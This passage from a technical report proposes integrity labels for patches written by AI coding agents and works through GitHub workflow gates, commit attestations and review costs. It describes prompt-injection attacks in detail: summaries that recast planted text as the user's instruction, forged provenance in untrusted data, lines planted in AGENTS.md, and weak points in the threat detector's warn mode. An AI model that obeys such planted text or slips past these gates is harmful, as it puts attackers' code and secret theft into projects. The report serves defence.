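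Every method so far assumes that a label stays with its text. Labels held only in a running program disappear when the run ends, so a note saved for a later run loses the record of where it came from, as happened with GitHub's agents before the memory branches. Cai and colleagues' benchmark includes such cases. SPA avoids the problem by saving the label with each stored result and showing later planners only a description of the result. In a version of AgentDojo that spreads tasks over several requests, 0.2 per cent of attacks on SPA succeeded.

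An agent can lose the record during a long run, when it replaces its overlong prompt with a summary. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested how nine open-source coding agents prepare that summary. Five first turn the conversation into plain text, in which only a written tag shows who sent each message. In these five, the summary presented text planted by an outsider as the user's own instruction in 87 to 100 per cent of trials. The other four, including Codex, keep the sender in a separate field, and the same attack never succeeded against them. Their summaries often kept the planted text, but as something the agent had read in a document.

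Most of these trials used the agents' real summarising code on invented conversations. Agents also acted on the false instruction less often than they recorded it. They acted on it in about 20 to 40 per cent of trials when the context was as full as in a real long run. Dabirsiaghi tried two repairs. A program that compared the summary with the user's stored messages caught 77 per cent of the false instructions and wrongly downgraded 2 per cent of genuine content. A warning in the summarising prompt stopped only 13 to 25 per cent of the false instructions.

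This attack does not change a context label held by the surrounding program. The summary is an output of the old context, so under the minimum rule it inherits that context's label, whatever the summary contains. The attack works only if the system recomputes the label from the summary, based on who appears to have spoken. The system would then treat the outsider's text as the maintainer's request, and the patch could end up with the merged label.

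Models can also be wrong about who wrote a text that nobody has summarised. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) placed false information about origin inside untrusted text and found that models often took it for genuine records. The attacks succeeded in 31.3 to 43.3 per cent of attempts across six models when they imitated JSON data, and in 33.3 to 100 per cent when they imitated the structure of web pages. Defences that held ordinary prompt injection to 0.7 per cent or less let up to half of these attacks through. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable to a stranger's comment that appeared to come from a maintainer. GitHub's filter would still label that comment none, because it takes the author from the account that posted it. A system that asked the model who had written the comment might label it approved.

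Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, reviewed 142 studies of AI-assisted programming and concluded that most of the proposed defences rely on a model's judgement. For integrity labels this reliance is circular. If the agent writes its own label into the commit message, the label is an output of the run like any other, and the minimum rule applies to it:

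$$I(\text{label}) = I(\text{patch}) = \text{none}.$$

A statement by the agent that no outsider influenced its patch is therefore worth no more than the outsider's issue.

The program around the model has to assign the label, because it can track which tool returned each item and get the author from the service that holds the account. It also has to keep the label where the model cannot write to it. The Copilot CLI prototype does this by sending labels in a metadata field separate from the model's arguments. The model can safely read its label as long as the check uses the program's copy, and Prudentia plans better because its model reads the label.

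## Recording the label on commits and pull requests

A maintainer may review the archive-extraction patch days after the run that produced it. By then, the program that held the patch's label has exited, and someone may have moved the commits onto a newer version of the main branch. The label therefore needs a carrier, a place to store it with the patch or beside it.

### What a carrier has to do

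Developers often rewrite commits before merging them. Rebasing replays commits on top of a newer version of the main branch, squashing combines several commits into one, and cherry-picking copies a commit to another branch. A carrier should meet five requirements:

1. A trusted component writes the label, not the agent.
2. The label belongs to the exact content, so that nobody can add code under an old label.
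3. The label survives rebasing, squashing and cherry-picking.
4. The merge gate, the software that decides whether a patch may enter the main branch, can read the label.
5. The record does not copy the untrusted text. Later agents may read the record, and a hostile issue title inside it could steer them too.

The requirement to survive rewriting is hard to meet because of how Git, the version control system behind GitHub, identifies a commit. Git's guide to its data model lists what a commit contains: the ID of a tree (a snapshot of every file in the project), the IDs of its parent commits, an author, a committer, the times of their work, and a message. Git computes the commit's own ID by hashing all of this:

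$$\mathrm{id}(c) = H(\text{tree}, \text{parents}, \text{author}, \text{committer}, \text{message}).$$

A commit never changes after Git creates it. Even correcting a typo in the message produces a new commit with a new ID.

### Places to put the label

A trailer is a line at the end of a commit message in the style of an email header, such as `Signed-off-by: Alice`. A project could record the label in a trailer such as `Integrity-Label: none`. Rebasing and cherry-picking keep the trailer because they copy the message, and any program that reads the repository can read it. But the agent usually writes the message and could add `Integrity-Label: merged`, so a trusted program would have to delete such lines before adding its own. A trailer can also become outdated, because a developer who amends a commit normally keeps the old message even if the code has changed.

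A Git note is text that Git stores separately from a commit, under the commit's ID. Adding a note leaves the commit unchanged, so a trusted program can label a commit that already exists. According to Git's manual page on notes, Git copies a note to an amended or rebased commit only if someone has set `notes.rewriteRef`, which has no default value. Git copies notes only for those two operations, so a cherry-picked commit starts without one. If the amended or rebased commit already has a note, Git joins the two texts by default. The note could then contain two labels, and the gate would have to use the lower one. Anyone who can push to the notes can also replace a label, although the notes' history normally shows the change.

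Pull request labels (GitHub's coloured tags) and footers (text at the bottom of the description) belong to the pull request, not its commits, so rewriting the branch doesn't change them. This also means an old label can stay in place after someone pushes new code. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, workflow authors can choose labels to attach to every pull request an agentic workflow opens. Such a label could record the workflow's minimum integrity level, but not what a particular run has read.

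A commit signature cryptographically proves that the holder of a key signed this exact commit. It covers the tree, the parents and the message, so any change to the commit invalidates it. It has no field for an integrity label, but it can protect a label recorded as a trailer in the commit message. If the signing service signs whatever the agent submits, though, it will also sign a false label.

An attestation is a signed statement about how a piece of software was produced. It identifies its subject by a hash and records its claims in structured fields. A program outside the agent's run can sign it with a key that the agent can't access.

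| Carrier | Written only by a trusted component? | Tied to exact content? | Survives rewriting? | Readable by the gate? | Free of untrusted text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer | Only if a program removes the agent's own | Until someone rewrites the commit | Rebase and cherry-pick; squash only if the new message keeps it | Yes | With fixed wording |
| Git note | Only if the project restricts who can push notes | Yes | Rebase, with a setting | If the gate fetches notes | With fixed wording |
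| Pull request label or footer | Only if the project restricts who can edit it | No | Rebase and squash, not cherry-pick | Yes | With fixed wording |
| Commit signature | If the agent cannot use the key | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, but it holds no label |
| Signed attestation | Yes | Yes | Depends on the hash it uses | Yes, after checking the signature | With fixed fields |

The attestation is the best place for the full record, and a pull request label can repeat the result for human readers. A commit trailer that points to the attestation is also useful. If the attestation contains the commit's ID, the trailer can't contain the attestation's hash, because each hash would depend on the other. The trailer can give the run's number instead.

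GitHub Agentic Workflows changes the agent's commits before anyone reviews them. The workflow exports the commits as a patch file, and a separate job applies the patch to a new branch, using the latest version of the main branch if there are no conflicts. By default, the job then pushes the result through GitHub's interface for signed commits. The commits in the pull request therefore have different IDs from the ones the agent made. The workflow's author can also have certain files removed from the patch. If the workflow issued an attestation as soon as the agent stopped, it could describe commits that never reach the project.

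The job that opens the pull request is a better place to issue the attestation, because it has the final content and the agent has already exited. The job would still need the list of what the agent read, which the gateway could save in a file that the agent cannot change.

### Finding the record after a rebase

Suppose the archive run starts from commit $A$ on the main branch and produces commit $P$. Before anyone reviews it, a maintainer merges an unrelated change to the documentation, commit $B$. Rebasing $P$ onto $B$ produces a new commit, $P'$. It makes the same changes to the same three files, but its parent is $B$ instead of $A$, so

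$$\mathrm{id}(P') \ne \mathrm{id}(P).$$

Rebasing a commit gives it a new ID, and a gate that looks up that ID finds no record. If the gate treated a missing record as clean, a routine rebase would erase the label. The gate should therefore treat a commit without a record as having the integrity label "none" until a trusted program has labelled it.

The record could use the tree's ID instead, which stays the same if someone only rewords the message. But the ID changes in this example because the snapshot now includes the new documentation. A tree also describes the whole project rather than what the patch changed. Recording the trees before and after the patch identifies the change exactly, but the pair no longer matches once the main branch gains new commits.

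Git can also compute a patch ID from the diff alone, as a sum of hashes of the file differences with line numbers ignored. The rebased archive patch keeps its patch ID as long as the unchanged lines that Git shows around each change are also the same. According to Git's manual page, the stable version of the ID can serve as a "key to index some meta-information about the change", so it could be used to look up a patch's integrity label.

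By default, however, a patch ID ignores whitespace, and in Python whitespace can change what a program does. For example, if the line that rejects suspicious paths comes just after a block that runs only in verbose mode, indenting the line moves it into the block, and the application stops rejecting those paths in normal use. Two patches that differ only in that indentation have the same default patch ID. Running `git patch-id --verbatim` keeps the whitespace, so the two patches get different IDs.

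| What happens to the patch | Commit ID | Tree ID | Verbatim patch ID of the whole pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone rewords the message | Changes | Same | Same |
| Rebase after an unrelated merge | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Squash, main branch unchanged | Changes | Same | Same |
| Squash after an unrelated merge | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Cherry-pick to a release branch | Changes | Changes | Same if the surrounding lines match |
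| Someone edits the code | Changes | Changes | Changes |

The last column uses one ID for all the changes in the pull request. If each commit had its own ID instead, squashing a branch with several commits would produce a commit that matches none of those IDs.

Patch IDs are meant mainly for finding likely duplicate commits in Git, so a match can help find the old record but isn't proof by itself. A trusted program that finds a match should issue a new attestation for the new commit. Matching by patch ID will miss a tainted patch that someone has copied to another branch and altered by a single character.

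For an open pull request, the project can avoid matching altogether by giving the pull request its own integrity level and lowering that level whenever someone pushes a commit with a lower one. This applies Biba's object low-water mark to a pull request instead of a file. Rebasing, squashing, or deleting the tainted commit does not raise the level, so a developer who wants a clean label has to open a new pull request without that commit.

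After the merge, a record that uses a commit's ID usually stays attached to the commit. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a security standard for how organisations produce software, and *Source* is its part on source code. From level 2, *Source* requires that a protected branch move only forward to descendants of its current commit. This rules out rewriting the branch, so its commits keep their IDs. The standard allows an exception when the law requires a project to remove content, and removing content in Git changes the ID of every later commit.

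### The label of a squashed commit

A squashed commit should take the lowest label among the commits that went into it:

$$I(\text{squash}) = \min\{I(c_1), \dots, I(c_k)\}.$$

Suppose a maintainer adds a commit to the archive pull request to restore the old test for the path check. The agent's commit is labeled none and the maintainer's is labeled approved, so the squashed commit gets the minimum of the two, none. If a person or agent resolves a conflict during the squash, the minimum should include their level too.

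Squashing also combines the commits into one, so Git no longer shows which commit made which change. The new record should therefore list the old records. After the merge, the new record may be the only trace of the original label, because GitHub's filter treats every commit on the default branch as merged.

If the agent wrote the commit message after reading the issue, the message's integrity level is also `none` until the merge and `merged` afterwards. A later agent that reads only merged material could then read an instruction that the first agent copied from the issue. This risk is inferred from GitHub's rules. To avoid this, a maintainer can write the squash message or use a template that refers to the issue by number. GitHub's workflows already add such a reference to the pull request, in the form `Fixes #N`.

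### What projects record today

Commits by Copilot have the most detailed record. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, Copilot is the author of each commit, the person who started the task is the co-author, and GitHub signs the commit and marks it "Verified". GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced a trailer, `Agent-Logs-Url`, that links the commit to the run's log.

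The log shows the model's reasoning and the tools it used, so a reviewer may be able to tell that the agent read the outsider's issue. But a gate can't compare a log with a required level, and the log may contain the untrusted text itself. The log is also stored on GitHub rather than in the repository. Users can't delete the log of a cloud session, but they can delete sessions that ran on their own machines, which GitHub doesn't share by default.

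Other agents are listed as the co-author instead of the author. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a trailer that names OpenAI's Codex as co-author, and suggests that a team could use it to require two human approvals for every pull request that Codex wrote. This rule would treat a spelling correction requested by a maintainer the same as the archive patch, because the trailer identifies the tool and not what it read. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a similar line, plus a link to the session if it ran in the cloud or under remote control. A guide on the personal site VelvetShark explains how to turn both off, so a missing trailer is weak evidence that no agent was involved.

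The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guide asks contributors to add an `Assisted-by` trailer when AI tools helped. It forbids agents to add `Signed-off-by`, which certifies the contributor's right to submit the code, because only a person can legally certify that. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

The rule used to ask for the agent's name and model version. In July 2026, Corbet (2026, *[PATCH] coding-assistants*) circulated a change by Christian Brauner that reduced this to `Assisted-by: LLM`, optionally followed by the names of analysis tools. Brauner argued that the longer form advertised companies for free and provided little useful information. The copy of the rule in one kernel developer's source tree already has the shorter form. Corbet also reported that at least one maintainer was deleting the trailers before applying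 patches, and asked whether the change would end the practice. Another 2026 proposal on LKML, the kernel's mailing list, would have removed the attribution rule.

In the discussion of Corbet's message, Konstantin Ryabitsev showed a more informative version, `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, and noted that it's easy to teach an agent to add these notes. That is convenient for kernel statistics, but an integrity label can't come from the agent. In the archive run, such a note would accurately record the agent's help with code and tests, but the reviewer would still not know that the task began with a stranger's proposal.

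SLSA comes closest to the right form. Version 1.2 of the standard SLSA marks as current. Its source track has four levels, which add up as follows:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The project uses version control |
| 2 | The hosting service preserves history and issues provenance, a signed account of how each revision came about |
| 3 | The hosting service enforces the organisation's own technical rules |
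| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches |

SLSA's example of an attestation uses the in-toto format. An in-toto statement has a subject, identified by one or more hashes, and a predicate, which contains the claims. A separate field gives the predicate's type so programs can parse it. For SLSA's summary attestations, the subject must include the revision's ID and may include the tree's ID.

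The provenance covers who made a change, when, and which controls the hosting service enforced. The standard leaves the format to each hosting service and gives examples such as attestations about code review, test results and vulnerability scans. None of the examples covers what a contributor read before writing the code. The definition of a "trusted robot" also omits what the robot reads. It requires that nobody can alone influence the robot's identity or codebase. Copilot could meet that condition even though a stranger's issue can change what it writes, because the issue doesn't change Copilot's identity or codebase.

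The standard also lets an organisation add its own properties to the summary, with names that begin with `ORG_SOURCE_`. A patch's integrity label fits better in a provenance attestation. The summary is the wrong place because it describes the whole revision and everything that contributed to it, so under the minimum rule, one old contribution from a stranger would keep every later revision at none.

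| Practice | What the record states | Does it state which untrusted text the agent read? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot commits | Agent, person who started the task, link to the log | Only through the log |
| Codex trailer | Agent | No |
| Claude Code trailer | Agent, sometimes a link to the session | At most through the session |
| Linux kernel trailer | That a language model helped, and some tools | No |
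| GitHub Agentic Workflows footer | Workflow and run | No |
| SLSA source provenance | Contributors, process, controls | Not in any of its examples |

These practices record which tool or account wrote a change, and sometimes where to read more. None has a field for the untrusted inputs or their integrity levels.

### A record for the archive patch

An in-toto predicate can already hold such a record, since a project can define whatever fields it needs. The example below describes the archive patch, with invented identifiers and shortened hashes. The last entry in the list of inputs replaces eleven separate ones. A real statement would also have a field for the version of the in-toto format.

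```json
{
  "subject": [{
    "digest": {"gitCommit": "8d41f0...", "gitTree": "c27b95..."}
  }],
  "predicateType": "integrity-label/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "label": "none",
    "baseTree": "19ea63...",
    "patchId": "5f08d2...",
    "inputs": [
      {"id": "issue 482", "sha256": "a3c71e...", "level": "none"},
      {"id": "comment 90117", "sha256": "44be02...", "level": "approved"},
      {"id": "src/archive/paths.py", "blob": "e90d17...", "level": "merged"},
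      {"id": "11 more files from the main branch", "level": "merged"}
    ],
    "policy": {"rule": "minimum of all inputs", "version": "7"},
    "run": {"id": "55120", "startedBy": "account 2071"},
    "signer": "label-service, key 4"
  }
}
```

The commit ID ties the record to the exact commit, and the patch ID lets a trusted program find the record after a rebase. The gate can recompute the label from the inputs. If the project changes its policy, the version number shows which records used the old policy.

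The record identifies the issue by its number and a hash of its text. A reviewer can use the number to find the issue and the hash to check whether the outsider has edited it since the agent read it. To avoid copying the outsider's words, the record omits the issue's title and gives an account number instead of a user name, which a stranger can choose. File names also need care if the agent has read a private repository, because the name of a private file can reveal a secret in a public record.

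Anyone can type a name in the `signer` field, so the gate has to check the attestation's signature against a list of keys that the project trusts. A valid signature shows only that the label service issued the record. If the agent read a web page that the service did not track, the list of inputs is incomplete and the label may be too high.

A list of inputs takes more space than a one-word label. At about 100 characters per entry, a run that read 200 items needs around 20 kilobytes, which is too much for a commit message but small for an attestation. Unlike a label alone, the list is useful if the project later discovers that an attacker had taken over a trusted account. A search for that account's comments would find every recorded patch whose agent had read them, including patches whose label was approved.

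### One label per commit or per line

A label on the whole commit doesn't help a reviewer decide where to look. By default, GitHub's workflows allow a pull request to change up to 100 files, and a commit-wide label of "none" gives every changed line the same warning. Labels on individual lines would help more if only some lines depended on the outsider's text.

The program around the agent usually can't determine which lines were influenced by untrusted text. If it keeps a single label for the whole context, per-line labels would only repeat the commit's label, and estimates of influence are too unreliable to use in a gate.

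Labels on lines also miss deletions. The simplest way to loosen the path check is to delete the line that rejects suspicious paths. That deletion is the most dangerous part of the patch, but it leaves no line in the new file to label. A label on the commit covers the deletion, because the commit is the change from the old files to the new ones.

Reformatting can also make a line's label misleading. Git can show which commit last changed each line, so a project could look up that commit's label and show it beside the line. If a formatting tool later changes the line's indentation, Git will normally show the formatting commit instead. Unless that commit has inherited the lower label, the line's label will seem to have risen from none to merged.

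An agent can get some of the benefit of finer labels by making several commits. If it renames a function and commits the change before it reads the issue, that commit can be labeled merged, while the later repair is labeled none. The program can give each commit the label the context has at that moment. This doesn't work if the run begins with the issue in its prompt, as it does when a maintainer assigns an issue to Copilot. The separate labels also last only until someone squashes the commits. To keep both labels, a project can put the rename and the repair in separate pull requests.

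## Deciding which code patches to pass, review or refuse

The project can use the label stored beside a patch to decide how much scrutiny the patch needs before it is merged into the main branch. The decision also depends on what the patch changes, because an outsider who influences a path check can do far more harm than one who influences a help page.

### The decision table

Suppose the main branch requires the level "approved". A patch is clean if its label is "approved" or "merged", and tainted if it is "unapproved" or "none". Its label is unknown if the gate finds no valid record for the commit. Security-sensitive code is code whose failure would give an attacker new powers, such as logging in as someone else or overwriting files on the server. Tests go in the same column as the code they test, since a weakened test can hide a fault in that code.

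| Label | Documentation | Ordinary code | Security-sensitive code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Pass after a quick read. A mistake misleads readers but never runs. | Ordinary review. The model makes mistakes even with trusted inputs. | Longer review by someone who knows the code. A mistake here is dangerous whatever caused it. |
| Tainted | Review every command and link. An outsider may want readers to run or download something. | Full review, with the issue open beside the patch. The outsider may have asked for a fault along with the fix. | Full review and a second approver if the task required the change. Otherwise refuse, because nobody in the project asked for it. |
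| Unknown | Treat as tainted. | Treat as tainted. | Treat as tainted. |

A patch that touches several kinds of file belongs in the strictest column that applies. The archive-extraction patch is at level none and changes the path check, so it is tainted and security-sensitive. The maintainer assigned an issue about that check, so the patch goes to full review. If the agent had also rewritten the login code, the maintainer should refuse the patch and ask for one without that change. (The dependency manifest, a protected file, has stricter rules of its own.)

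A project can sort most patches with a list of sensitive directories, but the list will miss ordinary code that the patch itself makes dangerous. The hostile reports in Trad and colleagues' study led to such patches, including a routine bug fix that loaded unsafe data. A vulnerability scanner can help by moving the patches it flags into the security-sensitive column. It should never move patches out of that column, because the better of the two scanners in the study missed at least 60 per cent of the successful attacks.

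Unknown labels count as tainted because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Treating a clean patch as tainted wastes perhaps 15 minutes of a reviewer's time, while treating a tainted patch as clean can put a vulnerability in a release. If cleaning up after such a release takes 100 hours, the extra quarter of an hour pays for itself as long as it prevents one bad merge in every 400 unlabelled patches:

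$$\frac{0.25}{100} = \frac{1}{400}.$$

The rule also removes an attacker's incentive to get the agent to rewrite its commits until they no longer match the record, because unlabelled patches don't get the lighter review.

### The gates on the way to the main branch

GitHub Agentic Workflows puts several gates between an agent's commits and the main branch. The first is a separate job that applies the patch and opens the pull request after the agent has exited. If the patch no longer fits because the main branch has changed, the job applies it to the commit the agent started from, and GitHub shows the conflicts in the pull request for a person to resolve. All the later gates depend on this separation, since an agent with write access to the repository could bypass them. Workflow authors can still give an agent direct write permission or add their own jobs, and GitHub warns that the limits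 on safe outputs don't apply to either.

By default, a pull request may change at most 100 files, with a patch of at most 1,024 kilobytes. At 40 characters a line, that is about 26,000 lines, far too many to review properly. For pushes to an existing pull request, GitHub sets a default of 10 kilobytes, or about 250 lines, and requires the job to measure the patch instead of accepting the size the agent reports. The archive patch changes three files and would pass either limit, because a dangerous change can be very short. Size limits mainly protect reviewers from patches too long to read, so a project could reasonably lower the limit for workflows that work from strangers' issues.

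The pull request opens as a draft unless the workflow's author decides otherwise, and GitHub doesn't merge drafts. The agent cannot override the author's choice when it opens the pull request, but it can later mark the draft as ready for review if the author has enabled GitHub's safe output for doing so on the same pull requests.

GitHub also doesn't run a project's tests by default on pull requests from Agentic Workflows, although an author can supply an access token that starts them. This makes sense for tainted code because running the tests also runs the patch, with whatever access the test machine has. But a reviewer may then spend time on a patch that doesn't compile. A project with labels could test clean patches immediately and tainted ones only on a machine without secrets or after someone has read them.

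TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* describes a similar hold for GitHub Actions in general. It advises owners to check who started the run, what changed in the workflow files, which permissions the run requests, and whether it downloads or executes unfamiliar code. An experimental safe output lets an agent release a waiting run. Among other conditions, the author must have listed the workflow, and no pull request involved may change a protected file. Under those conditions, an agent could still release tests on ordinary code influenced by a stranger's issue.

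An author can list reviewers whom GitHub will ask to look at each pull request, but a project that wants to require approval has to set that rule on the branch. It should also make sure that an agent can't supply the approval, because agents can submit approving reviews through safe outputs. GitHub recommends limiting agents' reviews to comments.

A project can also require a person's approval before the separate job writes anything. This suits comments and other outputs that take effect immediately, but for a patch it mostly duplicates the review before the merge.

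The last chance to stop a patch is at the merge. GitHub's merge tool for agents refuses to merge into the default branch or any protected branch, and this restriction can't be switched off. It merges only into a branch that has its own open pull request, and only after the required checks and approvals are in place and reviewers' discussions are resolved. An agent can therefore combine branches, but its code still has to go through another pull request to reach the default branch. The specification also lists an `auto-merge` setting but doesn't explain it. If it works like GitHub's ordinary auto-merge, the pull request merges as soon as it meets the branch's rules, so a tainted patch would get through on a branch that doesn't require review.

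### Whether any gate uses the integrity label

| Gate | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|
| Separate job | Nothing, since it handles every patch |
| Size limits | Number of files and size of the patch |
| Draft status | The workflow's settings |
| Held checks | The workflow's settings |
| Reviewers | The workflow's settings and the branch's rules |
| Merge tool | Target branch, checks, approvals, discussions, coloured tags and title |
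| Protected files | File paths |
| Threat detector | A model's verdict |

GitHub uses a run's integrity level to filter what the agent reads and to choose its memory branch, but none of these gates uses it to decide what happens to the agent's patch. A patch written from a stranger's issue therefore goes through the same gates as one written only from merged files, if the same workflow produced both.

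Pull requests from Copilot cloud agent, which GitHub also hosts, likewise take the same route whatever the agent has read. The two-approval rule that Vaughan suggests for OpenAI's Codex doesn't depend on what the agent has read either.

The simplest way to add the missing check is to run two workflows, one with a minimum integrity level of approved and one with a minimum of none, and give the second stricter settings. Each workflow's level is fixed before it starts, so the level can serve as a label. The label is rough because the filter doesn't cover web pages and treats text from trusted bots as approved.

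A more precise method uses the approval step that GitHub offers before writes. In GitHub's example, a job sends the run's number to an outside policy service, and the writing jobs don't start if the service refuses or the call fails. The service could look up what the run had read and refuse patches that fall in the table's refusal cell.

When a patch needs review, a trusted program can post a status check on the pull request, and the branch can require that check before a merge. The program has to repeat the check after every push. The project should also not give its agents the safe output that creates status checks, because an agent might use it to post a passing check.

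### The threat detector and its warn mode

GitHub runs a detector between the agent and the job that writes to the repository. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes the detector as a language model that reads the workflow's instructions, the outputs the agent has requested and the patch. By default it is the same kind of model as the agent uses. It answers yes or no on whether there is a prompt injection, a leaked secret or a malicious patch. One yes normally stops the workflow before anything reaches the repository. The workflow also stops if the detector fails.

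The detector assesses the content of the output, whereas an integrity label describes its sources. In the archive example, the detector would receive a patch that loosens a path check in a workflow meant to fix reported bugs, and might well find nothing wrong. The language models that Trad and colleagues used as judges received the hostile report as well, and still misjudged about a third of cases. If the detector flags a patch, that is a good reason to look harder at it, but the absence of a flag should not raise the patch's label or shorten its review.

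In warn mode, the detector's suspicion changes what the agent's request does instead of stopping the whole workflow. GitHub sets a fixed response for each type of request:

| What the agent requested | What happens if the detector reports a threat |
|---|---|
| Open a pull request | The pull request opens with a prominent caution |
| Push to an existing pull request | The push becomes a new pull request with the caution |
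| Merge a pull request | The merge does not happen |
| Mark a draft as ready for review | The draft stays a draft |
| Release a waiting test run | The run keeps waiting |
| Add a coloured tag | The tag is not added |

When the detector returns a warning about a new pull request, GitHub adds a caution with the words "agentic threat detected" and a hidden marker that other programs can find. It also submits a review that requests changes, gives the reason and links to the run's log. Turning a push into a new pull request keeps the suspicious commit away from code that a reviewer may already have read. GitHub aborts a merge because there is no milder version that a person could inspect first. Blocking the coloured tags also removes one way a triage agent could raise a stranger's issue to approved.

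Warn mode has two weak points. First, a review the agent submits goes through with the caution attached. The published rule doesn't turn an approval into a comment, so the project has to forbid approvals separately. Second, if the detector crashes or gives an answer the software can't parse, warn mode lets the pull request open with a notice about a detection error, while the normal mode would have stopped it. An attacker who can make the detector's answer unreadable therefore gets a milder notice than one the detector catches.

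Despite these gaps, the responses are almost those needed for a tainted label. A project could keep them and let either the label or the detector's verdict trigger them. The archive patch would then open with a caution even if the detector had found nothing, and an agent that had read the outsider's issue could not merge anything.

### What the reviews cost

Suppose a project receives 200 patches from agents in a month and follows the decision table. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements.

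| Patches | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 140 | 15 | 35 |
| Tainted, documentation or ordinary code | 45 | 30 | 22.5 |
| Tainted, security-sensitive code | 15 | 60 | 15 |
| Total | 200 | | 72.5 |

Reviewing every patch for an hour would take 200 hours, so the labels save 127.5 hours, or 64 per cent. The 15 minutes for each clean patch is an average, which could come from 50 documentation patches at 6 minutes each, 75 ordinary patches at 15 minutes and 15 security-sensitive patches at 45 minutes.

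The comparison with 200 hours overstates the labels' benefit, because few projects spend an hour on every patch. A project that divided the same 72.5 hours evenly would spend about 22 minutes on each patch. With the labels, it can spend an hour on each of the 15 patches where an outsider may have influenced sensitive code, and less on patches that no outsider influenced.

Label creep would upset the figures most. For 70 per cent of patches to stay clean when each run reads 20 items, the chance that any one item is untrusted can be no more than about 1.8 per cent, since

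$$0.7^{1/20} \approx 0.982.$$

This assumes the items are independent, as the earlier model of creep did. If every patch became tainted, 170 would need 30 minutes and 30 would need an hour, or 115 hours in total. That is still less than 200 hours, but reviewers would see the same warning on every patch and would probably stop paying attention to it.

Lost records would add less time. If a fifth of the clean patches, in the same mix of kinds, arrived without a valid label, the 28 patches would take about 8.5 more hours.

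Outsiders can also add to the review work directly. GitHub's default limit of one pull request applies to each run separately. If a workflow starts whenever someone opens an issue, 100 new issues could produce 100 tainted pull requests and 50 hours of review, even if every patch were harmless. A project can prevent this by having a maintainer decide which outside issues an agent works on.

The 15 minutes for clean patches might also be too short. Sun and colleagues showed that agents copy insecure code already on the main branch, and a patch containing the copied code still counts as clean.

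### When to refuse

A project could refuse every tainted patch. In the example, reviewers would then need only the 35 hours for clean patches, saving 37.5 hours a month. This policy would also stop any outsider's text that the labels had tracked from reaching the main branch through an agent.

Refusal means giving up 60 patches, many of which fix reported bugs. Reviewing a patch takes 37.5 minutes on average, so refusal saves effort only if the project can do without the fixes or a maintainer can write and check each one in less time. A project with few maintainers may have no one to write the fixes.

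Refusal can also leave a project less secure. Outsiders report vulnerabilities as well as ordinary bugs, and a project that refuses every patch based on their reports will fix those vulnerabilities later or not at all. In the archive-extraction issue, an outsider asks for a looser check, but the next outsider may report a path that the check wrongly accepts.

In public repositories, GitHub's default filter applies refusal earlier, by hiding strangers' issues from the agent before it writes anything. This avoids producing patches that nobody will merge, but a hidden issue can stay open from one run to the next, as happened on GitHub's own project. Refusing the finished patch instead at least gives a maintainer a pull request to close and a reason to look at the issue.

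Refusal therefore works best for particular patches. A project can refuse a tainted patch that changes sensitive code outside its task, or one too large for anyone to read, and still act on the issue behind it by having a maintainer ask for a smaller patch or write the fix by hand. The issue should stay open until someone has dealt with the bug.

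## Edits to configuration, dependency and agent instruction files

The archive-extraction patch also changes the dependency manifest, and that change needs a stricter rule than the change to the path check. The application runs the path check only when somebody uploads an archive, but the next build installs whatever the manifest lists, and a package can run its own code during installation. The manifest change is also harder to review, because the patch shows every altered line of the path check but only the name and version number of a new package, not its code.

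Configuration files include workflow files, which determine what commands run on the project's machines and what secrets they can use, and agent settings, which can determine what commands an agent runs without asking. Agent instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` contain a project's guidance for coding agents, which load them at the start of every run. Because all of these files control builds, dependencies or agents, they are protected, meaning that an agent's patch may not change them without special handling.

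Agents often make such edits when an issue asks for them, as the tests by Singh and colleagues showed.

### How untrusted text returns as an instruction

Suppose the archive agent also adds a line to `AGENTS.md` saying that file names with dots are safe and that the path check should accept them. The agent took this claim from the outsider's issue and recorded it as a useful lesson.

| Step | Where the claim is | Level |
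|---|---|---|
| The outsider opens the issue | Issue | none |
| The agent writes the line | Patch | none |
| A maintainer merges the patch | `AGENTS.md` on the main branch | merged |
| A later run starts | The run's standing instructions | merged |
| The later run reads only merged files and writes code | New patch | merged |

The integrity level rises at the merge because GitHub counts every commit reachable from the default branch as merged. The maintainer decided to accept a repair, and may never have considered whether a stranger's sentence should guide every later run. Merging raises the level of source code too, but an agent reads a source file only when it needs to, and reads it as code. The program around the agent places `AGENTS.md` among the project's instructions, so the model can obey the sentence without confusing anyone's role. GitHub's separated agent memory doesn't help, because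 `AGENTS.md` is in the repository itself.

A line planted in an agent configuration file may stay there for a long time. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 6,145 of these files from 10,008 public repositories and found that 58 per cent had only one commit in their history. After adjusting for age, the files received about 0.4 commits a month, compared with 0.6 for workflow files in the same repositories, though Madatha treats this difference as indicative only. A firmer finding is that 10.1 per cent of the files were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories, and about three quarters of the matching pairs belonged to different organisations. A planted line can therefore reach projects that the person who planted it never contacted, and nothing in the copied file shows where the line came from.

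The text can also return before anyone merges it. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security demonstrated attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged stole build secrets from the vendors' own repositories, where the agents ran in their default configurations. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that a single untrusted GitHub issue could start such an attack.

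The attack on OpenAI's Codex used two runs that shared a workspace, the folder of files the agent works on. Untrusted text reached `AGENTS.md` during the first run, and the second run, which had more privileges, loaded the file as project guidance. The workflow has since been split into isolated jobs that don't share a workspace. The demonstration shows that the attack worked on real projects, but not how often attackers use it.

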